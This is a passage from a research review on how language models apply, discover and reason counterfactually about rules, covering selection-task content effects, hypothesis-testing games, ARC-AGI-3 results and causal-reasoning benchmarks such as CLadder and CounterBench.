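| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

All nine models did better with deontic rules than with descriptive ones, with every prompt Abe and colleagues used. People show the same content effect. Qwen3-32B scored 60% on descriptive rules, which is much better than most people do but not reliable enough when the rule must be applied correctly every time. The deontic rules also describe more familiar situations, so the gap may not come from words like "must". An experiment that varied wording and familiarity separately would show which matters more.

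Some of the errors also resembled human matching bias, the tendency to pick cards that the rule mentions. With deontic rules, Llama 3.3 70B often turned over a card that satisfied the second half of the rule and so could not break it. It did this 62.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on the card, and never when the rule mentioned the opposite. Reasoning models did not follow this pattern with descriptive rules. Qwen3-32B made the same kind of mistake 17.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on the card and 32.5% when it didn't. Matching bias can't explain that difference, but negation may have confused the model in some other way.

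In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) found almost no effect of content. They tested nine models from 2025 or earlier on logic problems written in plain English and in sentences using Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, such as "All raths are uffish." On average, the models correctly judged which conclusions followed 81% of the time in English and 83% in nonsense. This is good evidence that they didn't need familiar words. It is weaker evidence against belief bias, because the English sentences dealt with things nobody has strong beliefs about, such as whether a particular human chased a donkey.

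The same models were often bad at proving an argument invalid, which required them to describe a small imaginary world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, a world with one dog and a cat named Rex shows that it is invalid to argue that all dogs are animals, Rex is an animal, and so Rex is a dog. GPT-4o scored 87% at judging validity but 10% at building such worlds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% and 13%.

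Rabern and colleagues suggest that most of the models judge validity by patterns rather than by checking for counterexamples. Trouble with the required answer format can explain only part of the gap, because about 73% of the wrong answers had a suitable structure but did not refute the argument. Qwen3-32B, however, scored 97% on validity and 89% on counterexamples. Its chains of thought averaged about 7.5 times the length of the others', so some of the other models might have done better with more written reasoning.

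A better test of belief bias is SemEval 2026 Task 11, a competition that uses syllogisms, the two-premise arguments that Evans and colleagues gave to students. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the competition's set of 960 English syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the competition measures the content effect by averaging the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and the difference between believable and unbelievable ones. A system that accepted every believable conclusion would therefore show a large content effect.

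Training can remove the content effect, at least for syllogisms. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a system on artificial examples and penalised it for letting plausibility affect its answers. It reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on three of the four parts of the competition, and 89% accuracy on the hardest part, which had several languages and distracting premises. Syllogisms have only 256 forms, so a system could score perfectly by learning which forms are valid. That would still be formal reasoning, since the answers would not depend on the subject matter, but it might not help with other kinds of argument.

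### Missing and contradictory premises

Experimenters can also delete a rule that a conclusion depends on and test whether the model stops drawing that conclusion. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, trained three small models to answer questions from a list of facts and rules. All three scored 100% on ordinary problems and on problems with an unneeded rule deleted. Deleting an essential rule reduced accuracy to between 25% and 30%, and adding a fact that contradicted the others reduced it to zero.

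These models seem to have learned which answers usually go with such problems, and to have kept giving them after the reasons for them were removed. The zero does not show that they broke a rule of inference, though, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Bao and colleagues wanted the model to detect the contradiction and stop. After they trained a model to check the facts before reasoning, it did this every time, and its accuracy on problems missing an essential rule rose to about 74%.

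The largest of the three models had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the experiment is weak evidence about leading models. But Golsefid found a similar weakness in more capable ones. That study included school problems with impossible premises, something like a box of eight eggs of which eleven are broken. The correct response was to point out the impossibility, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. They were much better at noticing missing information, scoring above 90%. So they could decline to answer, but they rarely checked whether the numbers were possible.

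### Instructions that conflict with examples

A rule in a prompt may also conflict with the rest of the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user tell a model to answer every question with "USA". They then added up to 50 made-up replies in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and asked one more question. They tested 13 models and repeated the experiment with several other instructions, such as always saying that the earth is round.

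When the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, Llama 3.3 70B obeyed it 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. These figures are averages across conversations of different lengths. Almost every model usually obeyed after one contrary reply, but only six of the 13 obeyed more than half the time after three. A model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, did not reliably predict how often it obeyed.

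The models kept doing the task for longer when it required varied replies, such as translating each question into Russian. Repeating one phrase may be especially difficult because the contrary examples then form a very regular pattern.

The content of an instruction strongly affected whether some models obeyed it. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed instructions of the same form 87% of the time when the phrase was true or fitted its training, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when it was false or went against its training. This resembles the content effect in Evans's experiments, except that here content affects whether a model obeys an instruction rather than whether a conclusion is accepted.

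With chain-of-thought reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 followed the fixed-phrase instructions about 65% of the time, compared with 17% without it, and Hermes-4 70B improved from 2% to 68%. In some of the remaining failures, Hermes-4 70B reached the correct reply in its reasoning but then wrote the wrong one.

The models also predicted their own behaviour unreliably. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would obey only 14% of the time, but it almost always obeyed.

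A single sentence can undo some instructions. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, using 870 pairs of words. For example, if "letter" now means "mouse", a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey should end with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from about 0% to 59%. But if the next sentence used "mouse" in the ordinary way, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse".

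People also use later remarks to work out what a speaker meant, so doing this is not always a mistake. It is a mistake when a contract or program defines a term, because the definition should hold until something explicitly changes it. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model and measured its next word without letting it reason first. A newer reasoning model might well keep to the definition.

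### No rule, or a rule against a habit

These failures have two main interpretations. The models may not be applying a rule at all, and may get right answers because the problems resemble ones they have seen before. Or they may be able to apply the rule, but a habit from training interferes, as belief interfered with logic in Evans's students.

For short programs, interference is the better explanation. If it is the cause, swapped symbols should be much harder than unfamiliar ones, as they were for DS-Qwen 32B and QwQ-32B. Interference would also explain why QwQ-32B recovered when the notation changed. There is some evidence from inside models too. FregeLogic cites research that found a circuit, a group of connected components in a network, that carries out syllogistic reasoning. Other components that encode beliefs about the world can disturb it.

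The Alice problem is harder to explain this way. If GPT-4 had a general method for counting a brother's sisters, it is unclear what habit would block it for one small pair of numbers but not another. It may have had several partial methods that happened to work for different numbers. The deleted-rule experiment also fits the view that the models were not applying a rule, at least when they are very small.

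Looking at the wrong answers is one way to separate the explanations. In the short program above, a model that falls back on the ordinary meanings will answer 7, while a model that merely loses track will give a variety of wrong numbers. If most of the wrong answers were 7, that would be strong evidence of interference.

Newer models are likely to do better on at least some of these tests. The experiments with programs tested no models released after 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already got almost all the short programs right. The newest models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, date from late 2025 or early 2026, and companies have since released much stronger ones. But reasoning models still showed content effects on the selection task, and GPT-5.2 still followed contrary examples about a third of the time with reasoning switched on. Higher scores on ordinary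 problems are therefore not enough to show that these weaknesses are gone.

If habit is the cause, changing how a rule is written may help. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that converting syllogisms into an abstract structure before judging them substantially reduced content effects. Similarly, a refund policy that counts only working days might work better with an invented term, such as "service day", than with a redefined "day", which has a strong everyday meaning. This would probably reduce mistakes but not eliminate them, since even unfamiliar symbols lowered DS-Qwen 32B's score by 18 points.

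## Experiments in which models must discover a hidden rule

A model that can apply any rule in its prompt may still be poor at discovering a hidden one. It has to propose a rule that fits what it has seen, choose a test that could refute the rule, and revise the rule if the test refutes it. A model can fail at any of these steps, and its success rate alone won't show which one.

### One run of the number game

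In Jhaveri and colleagues' version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, each starting set of numbers fits four different rules, and any of the four may be the hidden one. For example, the numbers 89, 67, 13 are all positive, are all prime, never increase, and include at least one prime. Suppose the hidden rule is that at least one number is prime, and a player starts by guessing that all three must be. A run might go like this:

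| Current guess | Test | Fits the hidden rule? | Effect on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are prime | 7, 5, 3 | Yes | None |
| All three are prime | 31, 11, 2 | Yes | None |
| All three are prime | 4, 6, 8 | No | None |
| All three are prime | 7, 8, 9 | Yes | Refuted |
| The first number is prime | 8, 9, 7 | Yes | Refuted |
| At least one is prime | 8, 9, 10 | No | None, and the guess is right |

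The first two tests could not have exposed the mistake, because any three primes include a prime. The player expects 4, 6, 8 to fail, and it does, which is consistent with her guess. The result also rules out "all positive", which she might have tried next. Only 7, 8, 9 exposes the mistake, because it fits the hidden rule but not her guess. She then has to think of a better rule, and her next guess is also too narrow.

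### How often models test against their own guesses

Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models play 80 games each. Three Qwen3 models are counted twice because they played both with and without reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it.

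Models that made relatively more disconfirming tests tended to succeed more often. Switching on reasoning, however, raised success while making such tests rarer:

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, without reasoning | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
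| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B tested cases that went against its own guess about one time in eight, compared with one in three with reasoning off, yet it found more of the rules. The extra reasoning presumably helped it propose better rules or learn more from each answer.

Some of the lowest scores may reflect no learning. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of games, and in all of those its first guess was right before it had tested anything. A model could reach 25% from first guesses alone, because each starting set appears in four games with different hidden rules, and the same first guess can be right in one of them.

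The generous scoring made the task easier than Wason's, but the models were never told whether a guess was right, which made it harder. Some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all three are cube numbers". Klayman and Ha's work suggests that, for rules like these, a low share of disconfirming tests is not always a sign of bad strategy.

### Prompts and training that change the tests

Two prompts borrowed from studies of people raised the average success of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. One told the model to pick a feature of an earlier example and test a set that was opposite in that respect. The other asked for two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for sets labelled MED, as in the version that had helped Tweney's participants. The success of models without reasoning rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt, possibly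 because they stated one rule and then gave its negation as the other.

QwQ-32B succeeded in 50% of games with the ordinary prompt. With the two-rule prompt, success rose to 58% and the model's ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests more than doubled. The opposites prompt raised success to 59% with almost no change in the kind of tests the model made, so the prompts did not work only by producing more disconfirming tests.

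Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the behaviour permanent. They had Qwen3 models play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt, then trained each model to make the same tests when it saw only the ordinary prompt. The training used only the turns in which the model chose a test, so it did not directly teach better guesses. Success rose to about the same level as with the opposites prompt.

The effect carried over to the Blicket test, which psychologists devised for children. Certain objects, called blickets, turn on a machine, and the player must work out which objects are blickets and how they combine, for instance whether it takes one blicket or all of them to turn the machine on. The trained models did better than the originals, but worse than the originals given a version of the opposites prompt written for this test. Training also helped Qwen3-8B with competition mathematics. When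 it could retry each wrong answer up to five times, it solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before training. The gain for Qwen3-32B, from 73% to 80%, was small enough to be due to chance.

### How guesses go wrong

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories of things instead of numbers, and its examples are chosen to make a natural first guess too narrow. A player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), guess "vertebrates", and have to discover that the rule is "animals", for instance by testing three insects. The player decides when to test or guess and learns whether each guess is right, so the procedure is closer to Wason's. A game lasts at most 20 turns.

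Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

Models without reasoning expected between 66% and 82% of their tests to fit their guess, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. So the stronger reasoning models in this experiment did look for counterexamples to their guesses. That seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results, but Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, many of them newer, while Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Newer training may have taught some models to test better, whether or not reasoning itself helps.

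The same model also answered the player's questions in a separate conversation, so wrong answers could have spoiled some games. A human annotator checked a sample of the answers. Wrong answers had almost no detectable effect on success, whereas the share of confirming tests had a large effect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini classify how each guess related to the hidden rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns in which the model made a test. The test refuted the model's current guess in 59% of turns for GPT-OSS-20B, about 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, even though GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own guesses more often.

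Models more often made guesses that partly overlapped with the rule in games they lost than in games they won. For example, if the rule is "animals" and the guess is "things that fly", a bat fits both, an aeroplane fits only the guess, and a dog fits only the rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such guesses was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won games.

Models also guessed rules about spelling, such as that every item began with "a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. But these guesses may be a result of failing to find the rule rather than the cause. Lost games ran to the turn limit, which gave the model more chances to guess a spelling rule, and a player who has run out of ideas about meaning may reasonably try spelling.

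### Learning from examples somebody else chose

It is easier to see how well a model proposes rules when it doesn't also have to choose the tests. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reused an experiment in which people learned what a made-up word such as "wudsy" meant. The learner saw small groups of objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, labelled each object as wudsy or not, and then saw the right labels. The experiment used 112 rules, with about 75 objects for each.

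On the 34 rules that used only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects, compared with 93.2% for people. On the other 78 rules, which involved comparing objects (such as "the only blue one"), it scored 74% and people scored 79%.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time before labelling. On the 34 simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time. It labelled 93% of the late objects correctly, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases. When the true rule was "circle and blue", for instance, it proposed "large and blue", which fit 85% of the examples. It found none of the 78 comparison rules. The original researchers did not analyse people's descriptions, which were mostly vague, so there is no human figure for how often the stated rule was right. GPT-4 is an old model, but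 here, as in Barman and colleagues' addition test, right answers often came without the right rule.

Long reasoning may sometimes make this kind of learning worse. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. Most models described the ordinary rules correctly more than 90% of the time. On one invented chess rule, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored under 25%.

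In one poker example, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 concluded that the hand with more different ranks wins, which also fits the result because the five primes are all different. A player who could choose the next hand could test this by playing five different ranks that were not all prime, but the models had only the record of earlier hands.

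Jin and colleagues attribute the harm to errors that build up along a chain of thought. In their mathematical account, the error after step k is

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

where α measures how relevant the step is, γ how far the model shifts its belief, and ε is random noise. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.8, each step removes 40% of the error and adds some noise. If the step pursues a misleading question, so that α is −0.2, the existing error grows by 10%. They conclude that there is a best length of reasoning, beyond which more steps do harm. But if γ, α and the amount of noise stay constant, the average squared error just moves steadily towards a fixed level. For it to fall and then rise, later steps have to be worse than earlier ones.

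The models compared also differed in size. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the experiment had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, so size could explain part of the gap. Jhaveri and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and the models found more rules with it on. That comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, though their game also let the models choose tests.

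### Keeping to a rule after the results change

A model may also fail to revise a rule despite clear evidence against it. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose between two opponents, Sam and Alex. For 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was much easier to beat, with a 70% chance of a win. The odds then reversed for another 40 rounds. Only some prompts included a hint, such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

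All four models were slower to adapt when they had the hint. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more flexible. Extended reasoning had limited effects, which varied between models. Choosing poor tests can't be the main problem, since a model that kept playing Sam would have seen its own results get worse. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake, often dropping an instruction it should have kept. The hint about Sam was not an instruction, so the models were free to stop choosing him.

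### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests all of these skills together, in games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. It belongs to a series of tests that began with puzzles by François Chollet, in which a solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying the controls and seeing what changes. The test measures whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes.

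Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, two of the leading models that spring. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one using OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

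The harness matters because a player has to remember what it has already ruled out. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used these features to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

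*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness at 81.2%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's memory features, with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. Memory apparently mattered more for this model than thinking longer about each move.

These results are strong evidence that some language models can discover rules by experiment. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. In another set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic models of the games, but asks how robust this ability is.

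The scores don't show how a model chose its tests, because good first guesses save actions too. The games are also deterministic, so a single unexpected result can refute a rule. When outcomes are partly random, a player who loses three times in a row has to decide whether the opponent's form has changed or the losses are bad luck.

Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find its own evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on it, compared with 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which supplies the examples. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2. These results fit the idea that gathering evidence is a separate skill from proposing a rule, although the ARC-AGI-3 games also require planning and memory.

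Software can supply some of the steps a model doesn't take unprompted. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model that test their ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and record confirmed and rejected rules in files. The best version scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 contest, though Frieder credits many design choices, not just this testing and record-keeping. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, a system that may act on a proposed rule only if the rule accounts for everything the game has done so far.

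### Habit or missing ability

The opposites prompt gives no information about the hidden rule, so a model that does better with it must already have been able to make and use better tests. The training results support this, because the Qwen3 models improved by imitating their own behaviour. Without such a prompt, the reasoning models in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment therefore chose poor tests at least partly out of habit.

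However, the prompt supplies the strategy by telling the model to test sets that contradict its current idea. Knowing when to do that is a large part of testing hypotheses well, so a model that looks for counterexamples only when reminded has learned the method incompletely. The models without reasoning gained very little from the same reminder, perhaps because they lacked the ability to use the strategy or the room to use it in such short answers. Habit also doesn't explain GPT-5.2-Chat's losses well, since most of its tests already went against its guesses and it seems to have run out of good rules to propose.

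A more direct experiment would give a model someone else's guess and a list of possible tests, and ask which of them could prove the guess wrong. If the model picked 7, 8, 9 from the list but kept testing 7, 5, 3 in its own games, its failure would come from habit rather than an inability to recognize a useful test.

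## Tests of counterfactual reasoning

Someone who has worked out the rules of a game can predict what her next move will do. She can also ask what would have happened if she had moved differently three turns ago, which is harder, because her answer has to fit everything that did happen. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, distinguishes three levels of causal question, which are easy to confuse:

- Association: what usually goes with what? For example, do students who have tutoring get better marks?
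- Intervention: what would happen if we acted? Would marks rise if the school gave every student tutoring?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this case? Ben had no tutoring and failed. Would he have passed with it?

The answers can differ. If the students who get tutoring are keen and would have done well anyway, they will have better marks than other students even if the tutoring is useless. Tutoring that helps most students might also have done nothing for Ben, who was ill on the day of the exam.

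### Possible worlds and Pearl's three steps

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed versions of the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Roughly, "If Ben had had tutoring, he would have passed" is true if he passes in the possible world most like ours in which he had tutoring. This leaves open how to judge which world is most like ours, including whether Ben is still ill in it.

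Pearl gave a procedure that answers this when the causes can be written as equations:

1. Infer the background facts from what happened. Pearl calls this abduction.
2. Change the cause, leaving alone everything it doesn't affect.
3. Recompute the outcome.

Suppose Y = 2X + U, where X is a student's hours of tutoring, Y is the improvement in her mark, in points, and U is everything else that affects the improvement. U averages 0 across students. Lena had one hour of tutoring and improved by 5 points. How much would she have improved with two hours?

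Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, her U must be 3. Changing X to 2 and keeping U at 3 gives 2 × 2 + 3, so she would have improved by 7 points.

Someone who skips the first step will leave U at its average of 0 and answer 4. That is how much students would improve on average if the school gave them all two hours, which is the right answer to an interventional question. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a prediction made without a sound first step as "only conditional generation with causal language attached". A test can't catch this mistake if it gives the value of U or has no U.

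### CLadder and its shortcuts

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, which became a standard test of causal reasoning. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes its 10,000 questions, which cover all three levels of causal reasoning (association, intervention and counterfactuals). A program generated each yes-or-no question from a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) and calculated the right answer.

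Models have improved a great deal on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this shows better causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions with the program used to create CLadder. They then trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, to answer them using only superficial features, such as the question's length, its first two probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase".

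| System | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The random forest beat GPT-5.5 without reasoning because many questions have shortcuts. When a question asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the answer. In one category, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not.

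Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a causal reasoner should need. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were missing, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from its many copies online.

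The shortcut explanation is convincing for most of the questions, but less so for the deterministic counterfactuals, in which causes produce their effects with certainty. The random forest did no better than a coin toss on those, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. GPT-5.5 must therefore have used something other than the random forest's shortcuts.

The results on a similar test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), are harder to interpret. It has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invented things such as "Ziklo" and "Blaf", so that models can't rely on what they know about the world. GPT-4o scored 53% with an ordinary prompt and 89% when given worked examples and instructions to follow Pearl's steps and then check the result. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged about 98% on 200 of the questions.

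Yet when Clarke and colleagues gave CounterBench to much newer models, all of them scored about 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. It would be surprising if GPT-5.6 Sol could not do what GPT-4o did with a better prompt. Half the right answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five types of question. The newer models, which were asked for one-word answers, may have done the same, or they may have interpreted the questions differently from Chen and colleagues. Someone would need to examine the individual answers to find out.

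### Programs with a hidden variable

CounterBench states every cause that matters. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object that a model can answer such questions by changing the input and calculating forwards, without ever inferring a background fact. Their own test hides a variable inside a short program. One of their programs works like this:

```
r = a hidden whole number from 2 to 8
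if x > 15:
    if r < 5: result = x + r
    else:     result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose a program returned 23 when x was 20, and a model is asked what the result would have been if x had been 10. Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. A model that doesn't work out r can only narrow the result to a range from −8 to −2. In some of the programs, several values of r fit the observed result, and the model has to list every possible answer. Running the program shows which answers are right.

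The table shows how often four models gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden variables | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 41% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |

Every question also had an interventional version, which revealed the hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues report that hiding it reduced the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet by 25% to 40%. Most models without built-in reasoning scored under 10% on programs with loops, though they could score over 70% when given the hidden value. These models could run the programs forwards but had trouble inferring the hidden value from the result.

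This gap could come from calculation mistakes rather than a misunderstanding of counterfactuals, because working out a program's hidden input from its output takes more calculation than running the program. To separate the two, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning once for strategy (whether it went through Pearl's three steps in order) and once for accurate calculation. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones, but their strategy was no better.

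The strategy ratings may be a little harsh, because Vashishtha and colleagues count trying every possible value of the hidden variable as a typical failure, even though this is a good way to find the right value when there are only seven. Another failure they describe is clearly a mistake, in which a model treated the problem as too complex and assumed that r was 3.

Training can improve a model's strategy for counterfactual problems. Vashishtha and colleagues used two methods to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programs with simple branches. Imitating a stronger model's solutions raised its score on such programs from 14% to 59% but didn't help on programs with loops, where its score fell from 3% to 2%. Rewarding it for correct final answers raised its score to 68% on branches and 8% on loops, and also helped with word problems that contained a hidden quantity, such as an unknown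 service fee. The reward-trained models received the best ratings for strategy, and many of their remaining errors on the harder programs were calculation mistakes.

### Structure, calculation or wording

A wrong answer to a counterfactual question might come from a mistaken idea of what causes what, an error in working out the consequences, or the wording of the question. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored seven models separately on four stages of the task, using 11 sets of problems. The models had to pick out the variables, draw the causal graph, identify what the supposition changes, and work out the new outcome. At each stage they received the correct results of the earlier stages, so earlier mistakes couldn't cause later ones.

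Most scores for drawing the graph were above 90 out of 100, but scores for working out the outcome were lower. On that task, GPT-5 scored 88 on a set of what-if questions and 69 on a set about writing code, while Llama 4 Scout scored 64 and 39. The graph scores are less impressive than they look, because drawing the graph takes little further reasoning once the cause, the outcome and the variable between them are known. Yang and colleagues also had no stage for inferring hidden background facts, and some of their problems, such as arithmetic in another number base, change a rule instead of asking what would have happened.

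Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in CounterBench. Of the errors they examined, 86% came after the model had identified the causal relations correctly. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several steps to Wrox. Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog and Wrox both occur. The model correctly drew an arrow from Druk to Plog but then reasoned that without Druk there would be no Plog. The arrow shows that Druk affects Plog but not that it prevents Plog, so a model can draw the right graph and still apply the wrong rule.

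Wording that has nothing to do with the causes can also affect a model's answers. Clarke and colleagues ran one CLadder question 100 times on GPT-5.2, which got it right every time. When they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it got the question wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question about different variables, it was right in only 8% of runs. Neither a misunderstanding of causes nor weak arithmetic would easily explain these differences.

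When a question states the causes, models seem to make most of their mistakes in working out the consequences, especially when they must reason backwards from an outcome. Arithmetic explains only part of this, since models also make mistakes on CounterBench, which requires no arithmetic.

### Premises that contradict known facts

Some counterfactual questions require a model to reason from a premise that contradicts something it has learned. For example, a model might be asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it had been built in Rome. To answer correctly, the model has to set aside the fact that the tower is in Paris but still use the fact that Rome is in Italy.

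*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models may either ignore a counterfactual premise or rely on it so heavily that they fail to use other facts learned in training. Both errors occurred even in a simplified task that changed one fact and needed only two steps of reasoning. Simple fine-tuning tended to teach shortcuts or damage the model's stored knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that larger models often fall back on stored knowledge when it conflicts with the prompt, though this depends partly on how coherent and reliable the conflicting information seems.

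Conflict with common sense does not always lower a model's accuracy. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning on a part of CLadder where the causal relations contradict common sense, and it scored 95%, about the same as on the other parts. The model may have reasoned from the stated relations instead of from common sense. It may also have relied on shortcuts in the phrasing, which would work equally well on both kinds of question because the phrasing is the same.

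### Causes that nobody has stated

In practice, what-if questions rarely come with a list of causes. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so they scored the explanations. They used GPT-5.4 to break each answer into claims and check whether the text supported the causal links between them. GPT-5.4 also graded each answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

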